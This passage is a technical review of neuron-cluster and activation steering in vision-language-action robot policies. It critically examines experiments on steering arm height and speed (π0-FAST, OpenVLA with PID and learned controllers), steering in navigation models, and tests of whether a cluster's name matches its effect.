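| Instructions in training | "place penguin in basket" | "place seal on blue plate" or "place seal on white plate" |
| Clusters | "low" and "high" | "slow" and "fast" |
| Measurement | highest point of the end-effector | average distance between successive actions |

None of the instructions mentions height or speed. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with 32 examples per step.

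Each cluster had six neurons, held at a strength of 10. The paper compares the clusters with three baselines: the model without steering, the model with extra words at the start of the instruction (such as "low place penguin in basket" or "slow safe place seal on blue plate"), and a set of six random neurons, also held at 10, that stayed the same throughout the evaluation. The results for each variant come from ten rollouts.

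### Height: the robot carried out the steered actions

In the height task, the arm executed the steered model's commands, so the effects of steering could build up as the arm moved and the camera image changed. Steering the "low" cluster produced the lowest trajectories. Steering the "high" cluster or random neurons produced trajectories similar to those of the unsteered model. The extra words had a weaker effect than steering.

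This result is the paper's most direct evidence that a cluster changes a robot's physical movement. The arm performed the same task with the same model, but its highest point was lower when six neurons had a different activation. The paper shows the results as box plots and gives no averages or significance tests in the text, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The lack of a visible effect from the "high" cluster is weaker evidence. With ten rollouts per variant, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the cluster could have raised the arm moderately without the experiment showing it.

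The arm's starting position can't explain the result for "high". Babu and colleagues object to maximum height as a measure because an arm that starts near its highest position may never exceed it. But the "low" cluster reduced the maximum, which it could not have done if the starting position had set the maximum in the unsteered runs. At worst, the starting position hides part of the "low" cluster's effect.

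### Speed: the robot carried out only unsteered actions

In the speed experiment, by contrast, Häon and colleagues ran the model once for every variant at each point, but the robot executed only the unsteered model's action. The distances for the "slow" and "fast" clusters therefore describe movements that the steered model generated but the robot never made.

For these proposals, the pattern was the same as for height. The "slow" cluster gave the smallest distances, and "fast" resembled the unsteered model.

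In this design, every variant receives the same images and joint positions, so differences in the arm's position can't affect the comparison. Pauses for grasping are also the same for all variants. For the narrow claim that overriding these six neurons makes the model propose shorter movements, this is a cleaner test than separate runs would be.

It does not show that a steered robot would complete the task more slowly, or at all. The unsteered model was always in control, so the steered model's commands never moved the arm. A steered arm would soon reach positions that the unsteered arm never visited, and it might approach the seal gently or stop just short of it. Captions on the project page describe video clips in which the robot achieves the task "at a slower speed", but the paper's measurements don't come from steered runs.

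The effect shown in the plot also depends on how the distances were calculated, which isn't stated in the paper. π0-FAST outputs ten future positions at a time. Suppose the unsteered model moves the arm 10 mm per step and the steered model proposes steps of 5 mm. Within one batch of proposals, the steered positions are 5, 10 and 15 mm from the start, so the distance between them is 5 mm. But if the calculation uses only the first proposal at each step, the arm moves 10 mm between proposals, so they are at 5, 15 and 25 mm. The distance between them is then 10 mm, the same as without steering. Because the "slow" cluster did give smaller distances, most of them probably come from within a batch. If some don't, the plot understates the effect.

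### Why "high" and "fast" had little effect

Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its ordinary trajectory as high and fast, which would leave little room for the "fast" and "high" clusters to change it. Comparing the unsteered model's speed with that of their fast demonstrations could test this, but the paper doesn't make the comparison. If the speeds are similar, the explanation is plausible. If the unsteered model moves at medium speed, it had room to move faster and the "fast" cluster failed to make it do so.

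For speed, there is some reason to doubt the explanation. Slow demonstrations take longer, so they contribute more recorded moments. If the three speeds were in the ratio 1:2:3 over the same path, about 55% of the moments would come from slow demonstrations and 18% from fast ones. A model trained on all moments equally should then lean towards slow movement.

The depth of the neurons might instead explain why only the "slow" and "low" clusters worked. The "slow" cluster has two early neurons and the "low" cluster has one, in layer 1 (if the paper numbers neurons layer by layer), while the other two clusters have none. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a push of the same size changes its direction more in early layers. Häon and colleagues could have checked this by steering with only the late neurons of "low" and "slow".

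The asymmetry may also be a general feature of robot policies. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5 and SmolVLA in simulation without word lists. Their method shifts internal states recorded during fast movement towards those recorded during slow movement, or the reverse. It raised and lowered speed in both models, but the decreases were statistically significant more often than the increases. The same was true of vertical movement. They did not add deliberately slow or low demonstrations, so the asymmetry is not limited to the UR5 data or to neurons chosen by words. This doesn't prove that the decreases were larger, because significance also depends on how much the results vary.

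Khayatan and colleagues also tested simpler methods that add a fixed direction to the internal state, which is closer to what a cluster does. Attempts to increase a property and attempts to decrease it often moved it the same way. A cluster test therefore needs to show both that "slow" reduces speed and that "fast" increases it.

Disruption alone is a less likely explanation here than in the simulation. The "fast" and "high" interventions also held six related neurons at 10, and the output stayed close to normal. If any strong intervention slowed π0-FAST, the "fast" one should have too. The opposite clusters are therefore better controls for disruption than the random neurons, which were probably a weaker intervention, but they don't rule out depth as an explanation.

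The random baseline is also weak because it consists of a single set. In simulation, Jin and colleagues amplified individual features that a sparse autoencoder had found in π0.5's action expert, and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. On one task they tried only three randomly chosen features, yet amplifying one of these by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher, and all 30 attempts succeeded. A sparse-autoencoder feature is not a neuron, but one random set that does nothing is a poor guide to what other random sets would do. Testing twenty random sets would show how often one lowers the arm as much as the "low" cluster did.

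### Extra words in the instruction

The prompt baseline is weak evidence that neurons are a better way to control the robot than language, because the fine-tuning data didn't link words about height or speed to the robot's movements. Every penguin demonstration had the same instruction, whether the arm moved low or high, and the seal instructions varied only in the colour of the plate. The words added to the prompts also made ungrammatical sentences such as "fast risk place seal on blue plate".

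*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that some policies hardly use the instruction. Khayatan and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they added phrases such as "go faster" to the instructions for π0.5 and SmolVLA.

The weak effect of the words makes the effect of the neurons more interesting, since overriding the neurons evidently affected something that the instruction did not. These results don't show that steering would work better than a model trained on demonstrations labeled "slow", "medium" and "fast". That comparison would matter most to a practical user, because anyone who can collect 120 demonstrations at chosen speeds can also label them.

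### Selecting a learned movement or creating a new one

The fine-tuning demonstrations already included the movements that steering was supposed to produce. From them, π0-FAST learned to carry the seal at slow, medium and fast speeds in response to the same instruction. Steering with the "slow" cluster may have made the slow movement more likely rather than created a new one.

Häon and colleagues say they introduced the variations on purpose and left out the labels to test whether steering could bring back a particular behaviour by linking it to a word. They also describe the results as zero-shot control, meaning control without training for it. That is accurate for the labels, but the model did train on the movements.

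Choosing among learned movements takes a much smaller push than producing a rare one. Suppose that steering raises the score of the tokens for slow movement by $s$, and that these tokens would otherwise have a combined probability of $p$. After softmax, their probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{s}}{p\,e^{s} + 1 - p},$$

which reaches one half when $s = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. If a third of the probability is on slow movement, as it might be with equal numbers of slow, medium and fast demonstrations, the required push is 0.69. If slow movement has a probability of 0.1%, as it might in a model that has seen only fast demonstrations, the required push is 6.9, or ten times as large. A cluster that works at a strength of 10 in the first model could do almost nothing in the second.

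Even selection would be notable, because the fine-tuning data never connected the word "slow" with the slow demonstrations. If the neurons' meaning explains the effect, the model must have learned the connection in earlier training. It could have learned it from text and images, as Häon and colleagues propose, or from other robots' recordings, whose instructions may sometimes have included words such as "slowly". The experiment can't distinguish between these sources.

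It also does not show whether the model normally uses these neurons to move slowly. A researcher could test this by setting the "slow" neurons to zero when the model would otherwise choose a slow movement and checking whether it speeds up.

Testing whether steering can create a new speed would require a model fine-tuned only on medium-speed demonstrations. If the "slow" cluster then made the arm move more slowly than in any demonstration, steering could not just be selecting a demonstrated speed. The OpenVLA experiment comes closer to this test because Häon and colleagues did not add slow and fast demonstrations to LIBERO-Long, but it lacks the unsteered measurements needed to show that either cluster moved the arm outside its usual range of speeds.

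## Task success under steering, and strength adjusted by feedback

Häon and colleagues measured how the arm moved. Babu and colleagues also measured success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completes its task. Their method, CTRL-STEER, holds ten OpenVLA neurons at a strength that can change at every step. They compared this closed-loop steering with static steering at strengths of 5, 10 and 20.

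### What a fixed strength costs

The comparison covers four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, with a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for each suite and 20 runs per task. In one test the aim was to raise the arm, and in the other to speed it up. These are the results for LIBERO-Goal, including two closed-loop controllers:

| Steering | Mean height (m) | Success, height test | Mean speed (cm/s) | Success, speed test |
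|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.056 | 77.5% | 14.0 | 77.5% |
| Static, α = 5 | 1.060 | 79.0% | 14.1 | 80.5% |
| Static, α = 10 | 1.057 | 77.0% | 13.2 | 59.0% |
| Static, α = 20 | 1.041 | 41.0% | 14.5 | 2.5% |
| PID controller | 1.058 | 79.0% | 13.9 | 76.0% |
| Learned controller | 1.062 | 82.0% | 14.0 | 83.0% |

Steering at a strength of 20 cut average success across the four suites from 71.37% to 27.37% in the height test and to 1.8% in the speed test. At strengths of 5 and 10, mean height stayed within 2.5% of the unsteered value in every suite, and mean speed also changed little.

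Babu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stronger steering enforces the concept more but reduces task success. Their LIBERO averages show the drop in success much more clearly than the effect on the concept. The strongest override, at a strength of 20, caused most runs to fail without reliably raising the arm or speeding it up. Mean height fell in all four suites, by 13% in LIBERO-Long, while mean speed rose in two suites and fell in the other two.

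Another measure, the area above threshold, makes strong steering look better. It adds up, over the whole run, how far the arm is above a level halfway between its lowest and highest reachable points. In LIBERO-Long, this area rose from 181.7 to 201.1 at a strength of 20 even though the mean height fell, probably because longer runs have larger areas. A successful run can end early, while a failed one presumably continues to the limit of 900 steps. An arm that stays 10 cm above the threshold for 150 steps and then finishes its task scores 15, but an arm that hovers 5 cm above it for 900 steps scores 45. Dividing the area by the number of steps would remove this effect.

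Success rates under static steering also differ between the two tests, which is hard to explain. Static steering has no target, so holding ten neurons at 20 is the same intervention whether the researchers measure height or speed. With fixed seeds, it should give the same success rate in both tests, as the unsteered model does. But at a strength of 20, success was 27.37% in one test and 1.8% in the other, and at 10 it was 71.25% and 57.9%. Something besides the measurement must have differed, perhaps the neurons, although the paper describes only one set.

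That set came from a search for direction words such as "up", "left" and "forward". The speed test therefore differs from the "fast" cluster experiment and does not show whether neurons for "fast" or "quick" would speed OpenVLA up.

### A controller with three terms

The simpler of the two closed-loop controllers is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller measures a quantity $c_t$ at step $t$, such as the arm's speed, subtracts it from a target $c^*$ to get the error $e_t$, and calculates a steering strength:

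$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I\, S_t + K_D\, d_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the sum of all errors so far, $d_t$ is the change in the error since the previous step, and the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the weight of each term.

The proportional term responds to the current error, so a slow arm gets a stronger push than one close to its target speed. The integral term keeps growing as long as the arm remains too slow, which helps overcome the policy's tendency to move at its usual speed. The derivative term responds to the latest change in the error. It prevents overshooting by weakening the push when the arm is already catching up.

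Babu and colleagues set the gains at $K_P = 4$, $K_I = 0.5$ and $K_D = 1$. They keep α between 0 and 20 and apply the same value to all ten neurons. The target height is twice the arm's initial height, and the target speed is 30 cm/s. Unsteered runs never exceeded either target.

Suppose that, 20 steps into a run, the arm moves at 0.14 m/s, up from 0.12 m/s one step earlier. The error is now 0.16 m/s and was 0.18 m/s before. If all errors so far add up to 3.2, the controller calculates:

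| Term | Calculation | Contribution to α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4 × 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Integral | 0.5 × 3.2 | 1.60 |
| Derivative | 1 × (0.16 − 0.18) | −0.02 |
| Total | | 2.22 |

The controller would therefore hold all ten neurons at 2.22. The paper doesn't state which unit of speed the controller uses. With centimetres per second, every term would be 100 times as large, and the controller would cut the total of 222 to its maximum of 20. That unit is unlikely, because the controller would then stay at 20 for most of the run, and static steering at 20 had a success rate of 1.8%, compared with 72.5% for the PID controller.

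If the unit is metres per second, the steering is weak. If the error stays at 0.16, the integral term adds 0.08 per step, so α would be about 8.6 after 100 steps. The paper mentions a "control horizon" of 20 steps. If this means the controller adds up only the last 20 errors, α would stay near 2.2, which is less than half the weakest static strength.

The same calculation is hard to reconcile with the success rates for height. If the arm in LIBERO-Goal starts at 1.1 m, the target is 2.2 m. An arm at 1.05 m has an error of 1.15 m, and after 20 steps with this error α is about 16. If the sum covers the whole run, α reaches 20 seven steps later. But the PID controller succeeded in 79% of these runs, compared with 41% for static steering at α = 20. The controller probably differed from its published formula. A plot of α over time would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't include one.

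A PID controller also needs an input whose effect has a known direction. The controller here raises α whenever the arm is too low or too slow, which assumes that a higher α raises the arm or speeds it up. In LIBERO, a strength of 20 lowered the mean height in every suite. If the controller raises α that far, the arm may sink, which increases the error and makes the controller raise α further. The controller also can't reverse the steering direction, because α cannot go below zero.

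*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses the same three terms in language models, but its feedback runs through the network's layers rather than through time. Its integral term adds up differences found in earlier layers, whereas CTRL-STEER responds to what happened at the previous step of a task.

### A learned controller for each task

The PID controller reacts to the error in height or speed and receives no information about the task. Babu and colleagues therefore trained a second controller with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the controller by trial and error to increase a reward. They used proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how much the controller changes in each update.

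At each step, the controller receives the activations of the ten neurons, the change in these activations since the last step, the ten strengths it last applied, and the fraction of the run that has passed. It then outputs a separate strength for each neuron. The reward is

$$r_t = r_{\text{steer}}(t) + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}},$$

where $r_{\text{steer}}$ is the arm's current height or speed, $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards completing the task, and λ sets the balance between them. They trained a separate controller for each task, starting from the PID controller's strengths.

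The controller's inputs include no measurement of height or speed. Those affect it through the reward during training, but afterwards it can respond to them only as far as the neurons' activations reflect them. Because each controller handles one task and receives the elapsed time, it could also learn a nearly fixed schedule, such as steering strongly for the first 100 steps and weakly afterwards.

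The choice of λ matters because the steering reward accumulates over time. Suppose that a run ends when the task is complete, that later rewards count as much as early ones, and that the arm stays at about 1.05 m. A run that succeeds after 150 steps collects about 158 for height plus λ, while a run that fails after 900 steps collects 945. The failing run would therefore have the higher total with λ at 500, but not with λ at 1,000. Babu and colleagues tried 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 but don't report which value they used for each controller.

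The paper illustrates the benefit of adjusting the strength with a task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Static steering lifts the mug so high that it hits the top of the microwave, while the learned controller weakens the steering as the mug goes in. But on average, adjusting the strength gave no advantage on this task. The unsteered model, the best static strength, the PID controller and the learned controller all succeeded in 50% of runs, with mean heights between 1.06 and 1.07 m.

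### High success with little steering

The PID controller's average success rate was 71% in the height test and 72.5% in the speed test. The learned controller reached 73.88% and 76.12%, compared with 71.37% for the unsteered model. Both controllers were far more successful than static steering at 20, but they also left the arm moving much as it did before:

| LIBERO suite | Speed, unsteered (cm/s) | Speed, PID | Speed, learned | Height, unsteered (m) | Height, PID | Height, learned |
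|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 11.3 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 0.832 | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| Goal | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 1.056 | 1.058 | 1.062 |
| Object | 14.2 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| Spatial | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 1.068 | 1.068 | 1.072 |

The learned controller was meant to make the arm faster, but it changed the mean speed by less than 2% in every suite. The PID controller's target was 30 cm/s, but the arm reached at most 17.6 cm/s. The measure that counts only speeds above 20 cm/s, which excludes pauses for grasping, also hardly changed. In LIBERO, the controllers seem to have preserved success mainly by steering little. The fair comparison is with static steering at a strength of 5, which also left success and movement almost unchanged.

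The learned controller may really improve the success rate, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. The main results list a success rate of 66.5% for the speed test on LIBERO-Long, but the ten per-task rates average 58.0%, the same as the unsteered rate. Using 58.0% lowers the four-suite average from 76.12% to 74.0%. With 800 runs per method, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the runs are independent. The corrected gain is 2.6 points, not much more than one standard error.

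The learned controller also had an advantage over static steering because it trained on each task separately. For the task-by-task results, Babu and colleagues picked the best static strength for each task. With those strengths, static steering averaged 72.8% success in the speed test and 75.6% in the height test, compared with the learned controller's 73.88% in the height test. Picking the best of three strengths after the fact inflates the static steering figures. A fairer test would choose the strength on one set of runs and measure success on another.

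The reward includes task success, so training could find small changes to ten neurons that help the robot finish without making it faster. The gain, if real, therefore need not come from better control of height or speed. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* aims directly at task success. It uses a few successful and failed runs to identify the parts of a VLA's internal state that matter for success on a task, then steers the state accordingly.

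Starting training from the PID controller's strengths also seems to help. Without this start, the learned controllers in the speed test averaged 71.0% success, about the same as the unsteered model. The paper's text describes a larger drop, from 75% to 65%, but this doesn't match its table of results by suite.

### Where feedback did change speed

The results from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot recordings, are more encouraging. Babu and colleagues ran OpenVLA on its pick-and-place tasks in a simulator called SimplerEnv:

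| Steering | Mean speed | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.93 | 40% |
| Static, α = 20 | 25.18 | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 18.90 | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 21.38 | 48.9% |

Here the learned controller made the arm 26% faster without reducing success. Static steering made it 49% faster, but most runs failed. The LIBERO averages did not show this trade-off between speed and success.

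A strong override speeds the arm up on BridgeData but has no consistent effect on speed in LIBERO. A controller can set the strength well only if overriding the neurons has some influence on speed. The paper doesn't investigate why the effect differs between the benchmarks.

The rise in success is less certain than the rise in speed, because the paper doesn't give the number of runs. With 100 runs per method, the gain of 8.9 points would have a standard error of about 7. The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with random neurons, so it can't show that the neurons' link to motion words caused the higher speed.

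Babu and colleagues also tested height steering on X-VLA, a model designed to work with different robot bodies, using the tasks in LIBERO-Goal. The learned controller raised the area above the threshold from 162 to 400, and success went from 59% to 60%. But the mean height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.037 m, and so did the 95th percentile, so the arm probably spent more time above the threshold instead of moving higher. Static steering at a strength of 20 raised the area further, to 627, but success fell to 25%.

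### Can a single pass control speed?

Babu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using feedback. They distinguish state-based concepts, such as height, from temporal concepts, such as speed and acceleration. One camera image can show how high the arm is, but speed depends on how the arm's position changes over time. They argue that OpenVLA cannot compute speed in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) because it sees only the current image. A neuron's direction may correlate with speed without the neuron controlling it. They conclude that a controller outside the network has to regulate speed over time.

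This argument is right about measuring speed, but it overlooks that the policy can raise speed without memory by making each movement longer. Each OpenVLA command specifies how far the arm should move next. If the robot carries out ten commands per second, a policy that outputs 1 cm movements moves the arm at 10 cm/s, and one that outputs 2 cm movements moves it at 20 cm/s.

CTRL-STEER works only if an override can change the length of a step. Its controller changes the strength α between steps, but the neurons can affect only the command that the network is producing, so varying α would not make the steps longer if no override could.

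The UR5 speed test by Häon and colleagues provides direct evidence, because the "slow" cluster made π0-FAST propose smaller movements when it had no feedback about its own speed. A single chunk of π0-FAST's output covers ten future positions, so it can also specify speeding up or slowing down.

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's internal state contains an adjustable step size. In π0 and π0-FAST, they trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, to predict each part of the robot's next command. For π0-FAST, they used activations from the first pass, before the model had produced any action tokens. They then pushed the internal state along a probe's direction, one layer at a time. Over 50 LIBERO episodes, stronger pushes generally changed the average command more, for all three directions of movement and all three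 rotations.

The result may not extend to OpenVLA, since the pushing experiment didn't include it. The abstract of another version of the study by Buurmeijer and colleagues describes action features in OpenVLA as "poorly linearly separable", while π0.5 represents them much more clearly. OpenVLA may therefore be harder to steer than other policies, for reasons unrelated to memory.

A better reason to expect speed to be harder to steer than height is that a fixed push changes movement in one direction, while speed is the length of a movement in any direction. Suppose a push adds 2 mm of upward movement to every command. An arm rising by 5 mm per step would rise by 7 mm and move faster, but an arm descending by 5 mm would descend by only 3 mm and move more slowly. Over a task with both movements, these effects can cancel out. To speed the arm up throughout, the push has to lengthen whatever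 movement the policy has chosen.

This could explain why neurons for direction words had so little effect on mean speed in LIBERO. The "slow" cluster in π0-FAST did not have this problem, perhaps because "slow" applies to every direction. One could test this in OpenVLA by holding "fast" neurons and direction neurons at strengths that push the residual stream equally far, then comparing the length of the next step the model predicts from the same images.

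Feedback still has uses that don't depend on the argument about memory. An operator who wants exactly 20 cm/s has to measure the speed, because a heavy object or a slightly different robot can change the result of the same command. In OpenVLA, smooth movement also requires successive commands to be consistent with each other, and a policy without memory can't check its last command. Feedback also helped in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), which changes the instruction instead of neurons. Rewriting the instruction as the scene changed worked better than choosing a new one at the start and keeping it throughout.

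### The same override in navigation

Makowski and colleagues (September 2026) applied static steering to robots that move through buildings. They studied four vision-language navigation models, CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA, but steered only two, using neurons in DualVLN and activation directions in AwareVLN.

In DualVLN, favouring "left" over "right" produced more left turns and fewer right turns. The neurons affect movement only indirectly, because DualVLN outputs arrow symbols and a separate diffusion-based network generates the motion. Neurons selected by words still changed the direction, although neither part has to output those words.

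Makowski and colleagues do not report whether the robot reached its destination in the five episodes they steered. A robot that turns left more often might follow its route better or end up in the wrong room. They also didn't test random neurons in DualVLN, so it's unclear how much overriding neurons unrelated to direction would change the turning rates.

AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. To make it do so more often, the researchers took the model's average internal state when it was about to reason and subtracted its average when it was about to act directly. Adding this difference to one layer at the first output token pushes the model towards reasoning.

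AwareVLN reasoned in about 12% of its decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a lower, fisheye camera. Steering at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 raised the 3% rate to 20%, 55%, 90% and 100%. Steering in random directions at the same strengths never raised it above 3%. This response to steering strength is much clearer than any CTRL-STEER achieved in LIBERO, although choosing whether to write a line of reasoning is a simpler change than moving an arm faster while it completes a task.

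In tests on a real robot, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. The robot always started without steering, and an operator switched steering on only after deciding that the robot had failed. The percentages fit 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times without steering and another 16 times after it. But the robot also got a second chance when it was steered, so some of the 16 recoveries might have happened anyway. Letting the robot continue without steering after half of the failures would show how many.

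This procedure is a simple form of closed-loop control in which a human operator keeps the strength at 0 while the robot is doing well and raises it to 3 when the robot fails. Steering therefore can't harm a run that would have succeeded without it. Makowski and colleagues suggest replacing the operator with an automatic controller.

The study doesn't show whether neurons or activation directions work better, because it uses them in different models and for different behaviours. One could compare them directly by steering DualVLN towards "left" with each method, adjusting the strengths until both produced the same number of left turns, and then comparing how often the robot reached its destination.

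## Whether a cluster's name matches what it does

Häon and colleagues named the "slow" cluster after the words its neurons promote. Anyone who switches the cluster on in a robot will expect more from the name. It could mean five separate things:

1. The neurons promote words that belong together, such as "slow", "slowly" and "slowest".
2. The neurons are active when slowness is present.
3. Activating the neurons slows the robot down.
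4. Little else about the robot's behaviour changes.
5. The effect holds on other tasks and in other models.

A cluster can meet any of these without meeting the others, and the published evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | Published evidence for clusters chosen by words | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The words agree | word lists for 24 neurons in π0-FAST and 10 in OpenVLA | lists for the simulated "fast" and "slow" clusters and for CTRL-STEER's ten neurons |
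| Active when the concept is present | apparently none | activations recorded during slow and fast movement |
| Changes the matching behaviour | "low" lowered a real arm, and "slow" shortened the movements π0-FAST proposed | measurements from a real robot carrying out "slow" commands |
| Little else changes | task success in simulation | the effect of "slow" on height, of "low" on speed, and so on |
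| Holds elsewhere | a few models, each with its own clusters | the same cluster on several tasks and in several versions of a model |

Agreement between words is the easiest to check, and can be checked without personal judgement. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) labelled the word lists of sparse-autoencoder features using three measures: how similar the spellings of the top ten tokens are, how close their embeddings are, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few of the top 100 tokens. A language model that judged the same lists without seeing the labels largely agreed with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

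The same three numbers would work for value vectors, and for random directions as a comparison. However, repeats of a single word raise the spelling score, just as they raise a keyword count.

### Detecting a concept and causing it

It isn't obvious what it would mean for slowness to be "present" in OpenVLA, because the model receives a single image and so a neuron can't respond to the arm's current speed. The neuron could respond to the word "slowly" in the instruction, to a scene that calls for slow movement, such as a full cup, or to short-step action tokens the model has already produced. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* notes a related limitation of its own method, that concepts from static images capture movement poorly and are hard to verify without annotations. Recordings sorted by speed, such as those from the UR5, would supply the annotations.

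*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind for learned directions instead of neurons. For each concept, two of the researchers looked at the ten held-out examples with the largest coefficients and judged whether the scene and task matched the concept. The learned directions matched much more often than random directions or directions with shuffled labels. Nobody appears to have run this check on the "slow" cluster.

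In text models, the words a neuron promotes are some evidence of what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of 2,560 feedforward neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For each description, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. Descriptions based on the neuron's promoted words, found by vocabulary projection, passed 71.2% of the time, and descriptions based on its most activating inputs passed 85.6% of the time. Guessing would pass about half the time, so a word list is informative but a poor substitute for recording activations.

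They also tested whether a feature's description matched its effect on the model's output. They amplified the feature and two random ones, then asked a language model which of the three sets of output text fitted the description. It chose correctly 45 to 50% of the time for features in feedforward layers and about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream, compared with 33% for guessing. In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

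Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse-autoencoder features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader concept than the activating inputs. For another 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

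Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this difference into two scores for sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 projected tokens. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises those projected tokens in the model's actual output:

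$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature, whose top words were various spellings of "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

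Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score made steering two to three times better, but on one benchmark that figure compares the selected features with scores from an earlier paper. The gains were smaller in their own runs, where selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at another.

They also found that features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the reverse. Most neurons in the π0-FAST clusters are in late layers, which is encouraging if robot policies follow the same pattern. The two early neurons in the "slow" cluster are more likely to be detectors. Holding them on might make the policy act as if the word "slow" had just appeared in its input. That can't fully explain the cluster's effect, though, because adding "slow safe"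 to the instruction had a weaker effect.

Choosing neurons by what activates them wouldn't solve the problem either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, in language models, the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the most effective set for steering it. Recordings of slow and fast movement could show what the "slow" neurons detect, but researchers should choose neurons for steering by their measured effects.

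For a robot, those effects have to be effects on commands. The output score above would reward a neuron for making a policy output the word "slow", which is useless to a robot. A better score for a set of neurons $S$ would be

$$O(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, m_{S,\alpha}(x_n) - m(x_n) \,\big],$$

where $x_n$ is one of $N$ recorded scenes, $m(x_n)$ is the length of the next movement the unsteered policy proposes, and $m_{S,\alpha}(x_n)$ is the length with the neurons held at α. At about 0.2 seconds per command, scoring 200 candidate neurons in OpenVLA on 100 scenes each would take roughly an hour. Scoring every neuron on just one scene would take about 19 hours.

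An average can still hide differences between scenes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in word scores. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The copying features' effects were mostly scattered, presumably because the right word to copy differs from prompt to prompt.

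Like copying, "slow" may require different outputs in different contexts. If it means "shorten whatever movement comes next", it has to promote different action tokens when the arm is rising than when it is moving left. A good "slow" cluster could therefore have inconsistent token scores even though it consistently shortens the arm's movements, so a test of its name should measure those movements in millimetres.

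### An "up" cluster that didn't raise the arm

Tcheng and Zhu (2026) ran the most direct outside test of a concept cluster in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*. They used Häon and colleagues' method to choose 20 "up" neurons by keyword in a version of OpenVLA-OFT that still outputs action tokens. They then measured how high the arm carried objects in LIBERO-Goal, with 50 starting states for each of the ten tasks.

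| | Unsteered | "Up" at 10 | "Up" at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry height, bowl to cabinet and bowl to plate | baseline | about 7 mm lower | no successful runs |
| Carry height, bowl to stove | baseline | about 3 mm higher | about 3 mm lower |
| Success, bowl to cabinet and bowl to plate | 99% | 88% | 0% |
| Success, other eight tasks | 96% | 63% | 2% |

(The paper gives heights as multiples of each task's normal spread, 22 to 28 mm. The table converts them to millimetres.)

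At a strength of 10, the cluster changed the height very little, and in different directions on different tasks, but it caused about a third of runs on the other eight tasks to fail. This is evidence against three things the name "up" implies: that the cluster raises the arm, that it does little else, and that its effect is the same across tasks.

In the same study, a change to the model's weights with only 256 trained numbers raised the arm by 120 mm on the cabinet task and 135 mm on the plate task. The result therefore can't be due to the arm already moving as high as it could, which was a possible explanation for the weak effect of the "high" cluster on the UR5.

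The test covers only one cluster, and the paper's baselines don't include random neurons, so it can't show whether "up" neurons do more harm than others. The model had also gone through reinforcement learning on all 130 LIBERO tasks after OpenVLA's original training, which may have changed the neurons' effects. Carry height is also an imperfect measure of "up", because it is a position and the word describes a direction of movement. A constant upward push should still raise the arm unless the policy corrects it at the next image, but the vertical part of the next command would match the word more closely.

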